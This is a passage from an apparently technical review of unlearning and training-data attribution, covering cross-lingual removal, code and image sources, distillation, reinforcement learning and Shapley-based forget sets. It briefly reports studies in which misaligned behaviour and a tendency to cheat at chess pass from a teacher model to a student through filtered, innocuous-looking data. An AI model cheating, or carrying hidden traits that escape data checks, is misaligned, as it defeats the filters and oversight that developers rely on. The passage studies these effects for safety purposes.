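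Changing only the script of a question can bring back a removed fact. In one example, the researchers removed a fact using Hindi questions written in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script.

Translating the forget set into every language did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep, so Skow and colleagues tried treating only three of six languages. Even the best choice of three left between 20% and 46% of the access to the forget set's knowledge in the other three, depending on the model and the set of languages.

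Removing facts from a model in many languages at once can still leave some of them available in one language but not another. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, removed some of the facts in all eight, and also tested it in two more, Spanish and Afrikaans. Their knowledge persistence score is the share of facts lost in one language that the model still gives in another. With the removal method NPO, the average score was 0.10 to 0.15 for the two held-out languages and 0.15 to 0.37 for the other trained languages, depending on how many facts they removed. The highest score was 0.44, which means that the model still gave nearly half of the lost facts in another language.

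The lower scores for Spanish and Afrikaans may partly reflect how little the model had learned in those languages. Facts that it could no longer give in English were the least likely to survive in other languages, with average scores between 0.05 and 0.17. At least for this model, a failure to answer in English is therefore better evidence that a fact was removed than a failure in Bengali or Tamil.

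### Disagreement about which languages matter most

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that removal in English usually spread better than removal in other languages in three multilingual models. If this were always true, developers could at least start with English. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught a model, in ten languages, about recent events and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the right ones. With a version of GradDiff, removal in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali, while removal in Bengali left 0.519 in English.

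Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, report cases with the opposite pattern. Removal in English reduced the probability of correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, but removal in Russian reduced the probability in English to 20%. They suggest that a model's knowledge is less stable in languages it has seen less of, which could make removal there more disruptive. Similar sentence structure was the best predictor of how well removal spread between two languages, but the correlation was at most 0.40, so it explained at most about 16% of the variation.

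The studies used different models, methods and ways of teaching the facts, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a developer can't draw a general rule from them for choosing languages. Lizzo and Heck found that removing facts in several languages together consistently improved removal in a language they had left out, and that removal spread better in newer models. The method that did best in their tests was their own.

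Some of the apparent spread of removal to other languages is general damage to the model. For all six methods in the study by Shao and colleagues, the average score in the other languages was between 0.04 and 0.16, lower than the 0.21 of a model retrained without the facts, so on average the methods suppressed too much. Shao and colleagues conclude that removal across languages is incomplete because scores stayed higher in other languages than in the treated one, and facts did still leak between particular pairs of languages, such as Bengali and English. After NPO, the score for similar facts that the model should have kept also fell in the other languages, from 0.76 to 0.39.

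Broad behaviours may transfer between languages more easily than facts. When Farashah and colleagues trained a model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages tested. This may only mean that a habit of declining to answer transfers well. None of these removal experiments used a hazardous subject, so they don't show whether suppressing dangerous biology in English would also suppress it in Russian.

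Even if unlearning English text also suppressed what a model had learned from sources in other languages, that would not show that the forget set included those sources. In the Turkish case, unlearning English text suppressed more than half of what the model had learned from Turkish documents, although the forget set contained none of them. If the developer had instead retrained without the English text, every Turkish document would still have been in the corpus.

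### Program code

A software project often spreads a method over several files. For the cipher, one file might contain the program that shifts letters, another the table it uses, and a third a description that names Vell. A filter that judges each file separately could remove the description but leave the program and table, which together implement the cipher. A search of GitHub by topic, like the one behind WMDP's computer security forget set, also depends on how owners have labelled their projects.

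Text filters can also remove harmless code. A blocklist written to catch attacks on computers could match "payload", programmers' term for the contents of an ordinary web message, or "dependency injection", a routine way to connect parts of a program. Notebooks mix explanations, code and results in one document, so keeping or removing the whole notebook may keep a dangerous procedure or delete a lot of ordinary statistics.

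Ruis et al. and Lee et al. both found signs that code influences a model's mathematics, which is some evidence that code matters as a source. But school mathematics is very different from laboratory work, and neither result shows that a model learned any biology from biology software.

Searching for code by what it does is more promising than searching for words in it. Gao and colleagues' CodeTracer found nearly all the planted files this way, but it needs an example of the unwanted code to start from. Without one, a developer could have a language model describe in plain English what each project does, then run the text classifier on the descriptions. The model would need to read a project's files together, since the table of letters is meaningless on its own.

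### Images, scans and transcripts

Whether a search should include images depends on what the model was trained on. If it was trained only on text, the captions and surrounding text in a scientific paper can be sources, but the diagrams can't. A model also trained on images could have learned from the diagrams, and a text-only forget set would omit them.

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) tested removal in a model that accepts both images and text. They fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, each with a photograph of a face, and then applied gradient ascent to half of them. The multiple-choice questions showed either the photograph or only the person's name.

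| Questions | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| With a photograph, people to forget | 78.0% | 9.6% |
| Name only, people to forget | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| With a photograph, people to keep | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Name only, people to keep | 76.8% | 29.2% |

Accuracy fell much further on the questions with photographs. Kawakami and colleagues suspect that removal may have broken the link between the face and the facts without erasing the facts. A developer who tested only with images would have overestimated the removal. But accuracy fell about as much for the people the model was meant to remember, so this is poor evidence about selective removal. Some of the 35.2% may also come from guessing.

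Removing knowledge of real celebrities, whom the model already knew from pretraining, was harder. It lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by over 90%, compared with at most about 10% for invented people the model had learned about through fine-tuning. If knowledge of a dangerous subject is just as entangled with other knowledge, success at removing fine-tuned facts may be weak evidence that the dangerous knowledge can be removed too.

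The researchers chose the form in which they taught each person's facts, and their experiment doesn't show how much a model learns about a subject from diagrams alone. It also concerned people, not hazardous techniques. The link between image and text could work quite differently for techniques, because a diagram can contain the method itself, whereas a face identifies someone.

A text search can also miss material in scans and videos. Software that reads scanned pages may misread a technical term or mix up the columns of a table. Automatic transcripts can also get unusual words wrong, and "Vell cipher" could easily become "well cipher". A person or a capable model could still work out what the speaker meant from the rest of the transcript, but a keyword filter would find nothing.

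### Searching across languages and formats

A developer first needs to know how much of the corpus is in each language, script and format. Extracting text from scans and writing descriptions of code make more of the corpus searchable. Translating the keywords and the classifier's training examples is cheaper than translating every document in a corpus of trillions of tokens. A translated keyword list will miss slang, local product names and unusual spellings, so people who read the language should add to it.

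Translation is more practical for documents that an initial search has flagged. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), people judged whether passages supported an answer, reading them either in the original language or in English translation. They agreed with one another about equally often in both cases, except in Telugu, where agreement was 8 points higher in the original. This suggests that English-speaking reviewers can check many translated documents. However, reviewers may all agree on the wrong answer if a translation drops a crucial detail.

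Multilingual embeddings avoid translation by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. They are better at finding texts on a subject than texts containing a particular fact. Shao and colleagues compared the correct answers to pairs of closely matched questions, such as two about different hurricanes. The answers were factually different, but their average similarity was still about 0.5, where identical texts score 1. A low similarity cut-off would therefore include many related texts that don't contain the fact, and a high one might exclude sources that word it differently.

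To predict how well removal would spread, Skow and colleagues measured how much closer a model's representation of a text was to that of its translation than to that of any other text in the second language. A developer could run the same check on an embedding system using harmless translated documents. The search is unreliable in languages where texts aren't closest to their own translations.

Attribution compares gradients instead of words, so in principle it can find a Chinese source for an English answer without translating either. The queries should still include English questions with answers in other languages, because Xiang and colleagues' model often learned a fact from documents in another language but could produce it only in that language.

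The developer should measure recall separately for each language and format, whatever the search method. Suppose a corpus holds 9,900 relevant documents in English and 100 in Bengali, and a search finds 99% of the English ones but only 10% of the Bengali ones. Its overall recall is 98%, but the 90 Bengali documents it missed remain in the corpus and may be enough to teach a model the subject again.

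## Capabilities acquired from other models and from reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of Vell messages with their solutions, all written by a second model. The first model learns to read the cipher, even though its corpus has no manual for it. Another model might learn the same skill without seeing any solutions, by guessing at messages and earning a reward for each correct guess. In both cases, no human-written document in the model's corpus explains the cipher.

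### Skills copied from another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which reveal much more about the teacher. Developers often use distillation to make a smaller model. They also train on synthetic text because, as Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the supply of unused human writing is shrinking.

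If the teacher learned the cipher from a manual, that manual is a cause of the student's skill too, but it is in the teacher's corpus. Let w be the weight of the manual in the teacher's training, y_j the teacher's output probabilities on prompt j, and f the student's score. By the chain rule,

df/dw = Σ_j (∂f/∂y_j)(∂y_j/∂w)

The student's developer can estimate the first factor from their own training run. Estimating the second requires the teacher's weights and corpus, which another company may own and keep private. If the teacher also learned from an older model, the formula gains another factor, and yet another company may hold the weights and corpus needed to estimate it.

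Even without this information, the student's developer can form a sufficient forget set from everything the teacher wrote. Deleting it all and retraining removes every route through the teacher, but also loses any useful ability the student gained from those outputs. To keep the harmless outputs, the developer has to work out which ones taught the skill. Solved Vell messages are easy to recognise as sources, but answers to general puzzles about letter frequencies are not. The teacher's developer can't fix the student by retraining the teacher without the manual, because the student's corpus would still contain the old outputs.

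Models trained over several generations on model-written text may lose some knowledge even if no one tries to remove it. Xie and Hu's review describes this "model collapse", in which models lose rare patterns first. Rare hazardous facts might disappear this way, but so would other rare knowledge, and developers try to prevent collapse by keeping human-written text in the training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

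A student can also pick up something from its teacher that never appears in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in *Nature*, in April 2026. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait.
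3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. The student now prefers owls too.

The same procedure can transfer misaligned behaviour. It worked when the teacher and student came from the same starting model but failed when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

The lists of numbers caused the preference, so a causally complete forget set should contain them, but no reviewer or text search would connect them with owls.

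### Why copying moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. For some prompt, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

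δ = η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this movement with the teacher's is

Δᵀδ = η ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ. The calculation doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, but it does require both models to start from the same weights. A student with different initial weights would have a different J, and the difference in outputs would no longer be JΔ.

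For example, suppose a model has two weights. The number lists it generates depend on the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls depends only on the first weight. The teacher's training adds 2 to the first weight and 1 to the second, so its sum is 3 higher. With η = 0.1, training the student to copy the lists adds 0.3 to each of its weights. This slightly increases the student's preference for owls, although the training only corrected the sum.

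A student can move towards the teacher overall but away from a particular trait. If the teacher's changes had been +2 and −3, the teacher's sum would be 1 lower, and the student would subtract 0.1 from each weight. This would bring it closer to the teacher but weaken its preference for owls. This can't happen if the teacher took a single small step to strengthen the trait, because Δ then points in the direction that strengthens it fastest. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that in this case copying unrelated outputs can't, to a first approximation, move the student away from the correct answers on the teacher's task. They also find that the number of outputs the student copies limits how much it can acquire from the teacher.

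Real training takes many steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied this case using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher trained on digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, yet it classified digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives about 10%. The student's updates pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Removing that component from each update reduced accuracy to 10% but left the student just as good at copying the extra outputs, which shows that its ability to classify digits had built up from many very weak effects.

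Ordinary outputs may transmit much less. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student copy only its answers about digits. A very small network passed on 41% of the confusion, wider versions passed on less, and convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost none. Transfer weakened when training had moved the teacher far from the starting weights it shared with the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in three language models when training could change all the weights. Transfer appeared when training changed only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) and used an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

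Tracing such a trait to particular documents is difficult even for someone who knows what to look for. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each list of numbers by how much more likely it became when the model received the biased instruction. A list's score correlated with its measured effect on the student at only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a separate student on each, the correlation between group score and effect rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. As with Matlin and colleagues' categories, the scores were more informative about groups than about individual documents.

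### Whether a new skill can pass this way

A short instruction can easily bring out a liking for owls in a model, which already knows what owls are. In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether a student model could gain a capability it had never had. They built a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. Because the weights were random, no document in the student's original corpus could have described the rule the network follows.

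The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to serve as the teacher, using 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers discarded any text that contained digits or words from the task. They trained a second copy of the original model to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, after removing digits, number words and similar clues from those tokens too.

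The table shows how well each predictor did on 3,000 new inputs. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Straight-line formula fitted to the real examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained only on the teacher's text | 0.00 |

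The original model almost never replied with four numbers, so the student had gained a new ability from text with no numbers in it. On this network, the student also beat the straight-line formula, which suggests that it had learned some of the curved part of the rule. Its average error was 3.73, which was better than the 5.46 from always giving the average but much worse than the teacher's 1.05.

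The main result comes from the most successful of three random networks. On the other two, the students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the straight-line formulas at 0.27 and 0.26. These students still learned something, since the formulas were fitted to real examples that the students never saw, but there is less evidence that they learned the more complicated part. The student trained only on the teacher's text learned to answer with four numbers but not which numbers to give.

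The effect was stronger for a skill the model already had in a weak form. The original model counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. Training it on 11,000 ordinary text answers to unrelated instructions, written by a model that counted better, raised its accuracy to 44.1%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when fine-tuning changed only the attention layers in both models. The same kind of data had almost no effect on Nemotron, a model from a different family (9.5%, against 9.3% for its control), although training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

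Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a tendency to cheat at chess. After training on lists of numbers from a cheating teacher, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They present all these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training.

These experiments don't show that a student could learn laboratory work from a teacher's poems. The random network is one fixed rule with four inputs, and even under favourable conditions the student learned it imperfectly. A laboratory skill combines many facts and procedures, and such a weak channel might not transmit it. The letter-counting result is more worrying for data filtering. A filtered model may keep part of a dangerous skill, and harmless-looking text from an unfiltered copy with the same starting weights could strengthen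 what remains. To test this, researchers could filter a harmless subject from a model's data, then train the model on text about other subjects from a related model that knows the filtered subject.

### What a student with fresh weights leaves behind

If hidden abilities pass from teacher to student more easily when both start from the same weights, a student that starts from random weights should not acquire them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested a related idea by trying to remove the ability to use Korean from 100-million-parameter models trained on equal amounts of English and Korean.

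Researchers first trained a teacher model on English alone. Two students, one starting from a bilingual English-Korean model and the other from random weights, then learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly. When the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Two models with nearly identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how easily they relearn a removed skill.

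Training an ideal teacher requires completely filtered data, so the researchers next used an ordinary removal method to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a new student to imitate that model. The student again resisted relearning Korean much better than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Suppressing Korean required labeling less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Because the student copies the teacher's remaining behavior, the documents behind the skill matter less, which makes the method attractive when nobody can find them all.

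However, a student trained from scratch can still learn anything that its teacher's outputs reveal. If the removal method suppresses the teacher's answers about a dangerous technique but not its knowledge of the underlying procedures, the student can learn those procedures from the teacher's other answers. Korean is also much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

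Training a large student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. For the test on WMDP's biology and computer security questions, they shrank every weight of a 2-billion-parameter model by a quarter and added no random noise. This slowed relearning, but the model lost 4.88 points on average on MMLU, the broad exam. Because the shrunken weights were still far from fresh ones, the WMDP test gives little evidence about what a student trained from scratch would fail to inherit.

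### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts whose reward is above the group's average. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the group has no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether this creates abilities or brings out those the base model already has. The case for the second view starts from the arithmetic. If the base model succeeds with probability p and makes four attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

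1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If the model's success rate p is 0.1%, it learns from only about 0.4% of the groups of attempts, and if p is 0, it learns from none. The algorithm can only reward what the model already sometimes does, so the ability must have been present in a weak form before reinforcement learning.

Whether a weak capability counts as "already present" depends on the test. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and further training raises this to 80%. On a test with one attempt, the model has gained a skill. But with 200 attempts, the base model would solve the problem at least once 87% of the time, so the skill appears to have been present before the further training.

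The other view is more persuasive for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes the task on average once in ten billion attempts. Even a run of 100 million attempts, like Beam's, would probably not produce a success. But if the grader rewards each completed step, the model can master the first, then the second, and so on. The trained model can then do something that the base model effectively never did. Rewards can also supply new facts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives an example in which a learner chooses between two options that give rewards at different rates. The learner finds out which option is better from the rewards alone, so no document needs to contain that fact.

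In some experiments, reinforcement learning could teach a behaviour only after fine-tuning had given the model a weak starting ability. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, had to fine-tune a model on ten examples for 200 steps before reinforcement learning could teach it to answer one nonsense word with another. Nautiyal notes that Jørgenvåg and colleagues needed roughly 100 examples before GRPO could teach a model misaligned behaviour. Both results fit the view that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has. But a model might well produce part of a useful method by chance, while it has no reason to produce a particular nonsense word.

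Removing a forget set from pretraining might also prevent the skill from appearing later if those documents supplied the weak starting ability, but not if practice can build the skill from general abilities. One could test this directly by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reinforcement learning on harmless tasks in the removed subject and checking whether the filtered model catches up.

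### Tracing a behaviour to episodes

An episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, seems to be the natural counterpart of a document. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) was the first study to apply data attribution to reinforcement learning in which the model keeps generating new data. It measured the effect of recent episodes on a nearby version of the model. *RL-IF* (2026) extended this to effects over several rounds of training, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) used influence scores to filter out episodes with faulty reasoning. Filtering can improve training even if the scores are rough, but building a forget set requires identifying the right episodes.

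Nautiyal tested whether gradient-based methods can do that. For the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a randomly chosen half of the attempts received a bonus if they contained the nonsense word. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the boosted attempts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out random attempts made no difference, so the boosted attempts were a cause of the behaviour.

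The methods found boosted attempts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, did almost as well overall and sometimes better. The bonus had made rewards within a group unequal, which produces larger gradients. Among the early steps that had changed the model, no method did noticeably better than chance.

Scoring attempts separately gave inconclusive results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored between 0.45 and 0.63 in five tests, and two tests of the same model gave 0.62 and 0.53. A simpler measure, the probability the model assigned to its own response, did at least as well before Nautiyal corrected for it. These tests also used newly generated attempts, because the original text was missing from the logs. The only consistent signal came from the gradient of the nonsense word itself, which is usually obscured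 when the whole response is scored. A real skill spread over a long answer would have no such word.

### What a "document" would be

The definition of a retrained model, A(D∖S), assumes that the rest of the corpus stays the same when S is removed. In reinforcement learning it doesn't, because later episodes depend on what the model learned from earlier ones. Rege distinguishes two meanings of removing an episode. In *replay*, the model skips that episode's update but trains on the later episodes as recorded. In *recollection*, it skips the update and then makes new attempts.

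Suppose a model learning Vell counts letter frequencies in one early attempt and earns a reward. The reward leads it to try this more often, and hundreds of later episodes use the method. Removing the first episode hardly matters under replay, because the later ones still teach the method. Under recollection, the model might never learn the method without that episode. Rege gives a case in which an episode seems to help under replay but does harm under recollection.

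Rege also proves that replaying recorded data can't, in general, reveal the recollection effect, however many times the data is replayed. A developer can recover the effect when the model influences later data only through choices whose probabilities are known, and the records include enough of the choices the altered model would make. A language model answering a fixed set of questions with a fixed grader may come close to this, since the developer can calculate the probability of each answer. The proof that the effect can be recovered no longer applies if the system picks harder tasks as the model improves, or changes the grader, and how those changes depend on the model is unknown.

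Units larger than a single episode are easier to remove. *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of self-driving agents, describes two examples. Deshmukh and colleagues retrained an agent without groups of similar episodes, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues estimated the influence of each source of reward. For a hazardous capability, the most useful entry on a forget list is probably a task together with its grader. Deleting the task stops the model from practicing it, but if only an episode is deleted, the model can generate a similar one when it trains again.

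## Whether there is a single complete forget set

Suppose a model learns to read the Vell cipher only if it trains on both a manual and the matching table of letters. The corpus holds two manuals with the same content, A1 and A2, and one copy of the table, B. The capability therefore appears if the corpus contains (A1 or A2) and B.

A developer can remove the model's ability to read Vell by retraining it without B or without both manuals, A1 and A2. {B} and {A1, A2} are each minimal removal sets, because the skill would survive if the developer kept any document in the set being deleted. The two sets have no document in common, so "every document responsible" could mean B, the two manuals, or all three.

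### Scoring each document separately

Suppose a model can learn a skill only from table B together with either of two manuals. Leave-one-out retraining gives B a score of 1 and each manual a score of 0, since the model can still learn from the other manual. If the corpus holds two copies of the table, all four documents score 0, although the skill depends entirely on them.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, deals with redundancy better. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the documents to an empty corpus in random order. A document's Shapley value is the average change in the capability at the moment that document joins. Let v(G) be 1 if a model trained on the group of documents G has the skill and 0 otherwise. With n documents in total, the value of document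 i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ] / binom(n−1, |G|)

The sum runs over every group G that leaves out i, and binom(n−1, |G|) is the number of such groups of size |G|. Three documents can arrive in six orders. B completes the skill in four of them, and each manual completes it in one. The values are therefore 2/3 for B and 1/6 for each manual. With two copies of the table, each of the four documents gets 1/4.

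The Shapley value is the only formula that meets four conditions Shapley set. A document that always adds the same amount gets that amount, interchangeable documents get equal values, values for two tests add up when the tests do, and all the values together equal the full model's score. Wang and Jia (2022) argue in *Data Banzhaf* that data valuation can do without the last condition. They prefer the Banzhaf value, which averages a document's effect over all groups with equal weight and produces rankings that withstand more noise. It gives B 3/4 and each manual 1/4. If a developer lists every document that scores above 0.2, the list contains only B under the Shapley value but all three documents under the Banzhaf value.

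Neither value can reliably pick out a forget set. In the corpus with two manuals and two tables, deleting A1 and A2 removes the skill but deleting A1 and B1 doesn't, even though both pairs have Shapley values that add up to 1/2. No other scores would work either. Suppose deletion removed the skill exactly when the deleted documents' scores added up to at least t. The two manuals would total at least t, and so would the two tables, so all four documents would total at least 2t. But A1 and B1 would total less than t, and so would A2 and B2, so all four would also total less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

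Shapley values also take far too much computation. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) points out that an exact calculation could require training on the order of 2ⁿ models. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders and stop adding data once more data hardly changes the result, but this still requires training many models.

### What a forget set has to break

Call any group of documents that is enough to teach the skill a teaching collection. The smallest ones here are {A1, B} and {A2, B}. If adding documents never reduces the capability, a simple rule connects teaching collections with forget sets:

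1. If a forget set misses a teaching collection completely, that collection stays in the corpus and the retrained model learns the skill.
2. If a forget set takes at least one document from every teaching collection, what remains can't be a teaching collection, so the retrained model doesn't learn it.

A minimal removal set is therefore a minimal set that contains at least one document from every teaching collection. B is in both collections above, so deleting it is enough. A1 is in only one, so a developer who deletes A1 instead must also delete A2.

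Researchers who study why a classifier made a particular prediction use the same relation, with features of the input in place of documents. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis. The relation also holds in reverse, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) explains, so a minimal teaching collection is a minimal set that contains at least one document from every removal set.

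*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that a feature occurs in some minimal set of one kind exactly when it occurs in some minimal set of the other. For documents, this means that those in at least one minimal removal set are the same as those in at least one minimal teaching collection. These documents form a single, definite set, which is {A1, A2, B} in the example. This is probably the best meaning for "every document responsible", but the set can be very large. In the experiment where a model inferred Paris from distances, almost any few of the roughly 5,000 documents could help to identify the city, so nearly all of them would belong to the set.

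### Suppression, degrees and chance

The rule fails when some documents suppress the capability. Suppose the corpus also contains C, a page of wrongly solved messages that prevents the model from learning Vell unless it trains on both manuals. Deleting A1 alone then removes the skill, but deleting C as well restores it, because A2 and B are enough to teach Vell without C. A longer forget set can therefore be worse than a shorter one, and a search by subject would probably list C.

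For features, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the relation holds if and only if adding more features never reverses the result. Real training data doesn't always meet that condition. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the patients with the lowest Shapley values from a medical dataset, the retrained model became more accurate. A developer therefore can't assume that adding documents to a sufficient forget set keeps it sufficient.

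Most capabilities also come in degrees. Suppose the model reads 80 of 100 messages when trained on everything, 60 when trained on the table and one manual, 15 on the table alone, and 10 on the manuals alone. The minimal removal sets depend on how low the score must fall for the capability to count as absent.

| Absent if the model reads fewer than | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|
| 70 messages | {A1}, {A2}, {B} |
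| 25 messages | {B}, {A1, A2} |
| 12 messages | {B} |

At the strictest pass mark there is only one minimal removal set, so whether a capability has a unique minimal removal set can depend on the test.

Because training is random, the standard needs a second threshold, for the share of runs in which the skill may appear. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a version of the relation for sets of features that meet a probability threshold, which suggests that removal sets still make sense when training is random. But checking one then takes many more retraining runs. To be 95% confident that the skill appears in fewer than 1% of runs, a developer would need about 299 runs in which it never appears, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Those runs would take more than 20 years at the speed of Beam's pretraining.

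Noise affects the scores of individual documents even more. Wang and Jia calculated values for 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were nearly unrelated. Averaging the capability over many runs before calculating the values would solve this in principle, but it would take much more compute.

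### Why taking the top of a ranking can fail

Forget sets based on attribution usually consist of the documents with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this method can fail to find the k examples whose joint removal changes a prediction most. It can fail even in linear regression, where researchers generally regard influence functions as accurate.

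The scores of individual examples can already be wrong. Let h be an example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for unusual inputs with a strong pull on the fitted line. Removing the example changes the prediction by

influence estimate / (1 − h)

so the influence function's underestimate is worst for examples with high leverage. The most influential example may therefore not rank first.

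Correcting for leverage gives the exact effect of removing any one example, but choosing the top k by exact effects can still fail. Similar examples can amplify one another. If the data contains c identical copies of an example, removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one, which is always more than c when there are at least two copies. Suppose a model fits the mean of the numbers 0, 0, 6 and 6, which is 3. Removing one 6 lowers the mean by 1, to 2, but removing both lowers it by 3, to 0. The formula agrees, with c = 2 and h = 1/4.

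Effects can also partly cancel, so that removing either of two examples raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing only the one with the larger effect. A ranking would still include both. Hu and colleagues' theorems establish that datasets with these problems exist, but don't show how common they are.

An adaptive method removes the top example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. In tests on the strength of concrete, waveforms and handwritten digits, the groups it found were more influential than those found by a single ranking, at every group size. For the corpus with two manuals and two tables, all the scores start at zero, but if the method deletes A1 anyway, A2 then scores 1 and is deleted next. With three copies of everything, one deletion would still leave all the scores at zero. Hu and colleagues prove that the adaptive method can also fail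 when copies amplify one another, because it can't undo a wrong first choice.

These results also raise a problem for the linear datamodeling score, which tests an attribution method by adding up the scores it gives to the removed documents. Hu and colleagues point out that a method might do well on this test because its scores fit the mistaken assumption that the effects of removing documents are additive.

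### Adding interactions to the estimate

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples to the usual sum. Let f be the model's error on a test, H_f the matrix of second derivatives of f, and u_z = H⁻¹∇L(z), where H and L are the Hessian and the training error as before. If u_G is the sum of u_z over a group G, removing the group from N training examples changes f by approximately

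(1/N) ∇fᵀ u_G + (1/2N²) u_Gᵀ H_f u_G

The first part is the ordinary influence of the group. The second part compares every pair of examples in the group and is positive when the two affect the test in similar ways. If two manuals both reduce the model's error on Vell, the estimated harm from deleting both is therefore greater than the sum of the estimated harms from deleting each alone, which is the right direction for a forget set.

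Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with actual retraining for six pairs of a dataset and a small model. They deliberately used groups of similar examples, which are hard for additive methods. In all six pairs, the new estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects, up to 0.67 higher than that of ordinary influence.

They also used it to choose about 5% of 270,000 fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B, penalizing candidates that duplicated earlier choices. The method gave the best results on five of seven tasks and averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence functions, which tended to choose redundant examples. This is good evidence that interactions matter in language models, but it concerns which data to add, and nobody tested whether the method finds all the data that must be removed.

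The correction is only partial because it still treats the change in the weights as a sum of separate changes. When f is a linear function of the weights, H_f is zero and the new term disappears. In the example of the mean, the corrected estimate for removing both sixes is still a fall of 1.5, half the true fall of 3. Hu and colleagues' proofs also use linear targets, so the correction doesn't fix those failures. An earlier correction by Basu and colleagues (2020) does adjust the change in the weights, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable.

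### Several ways to remove one fact

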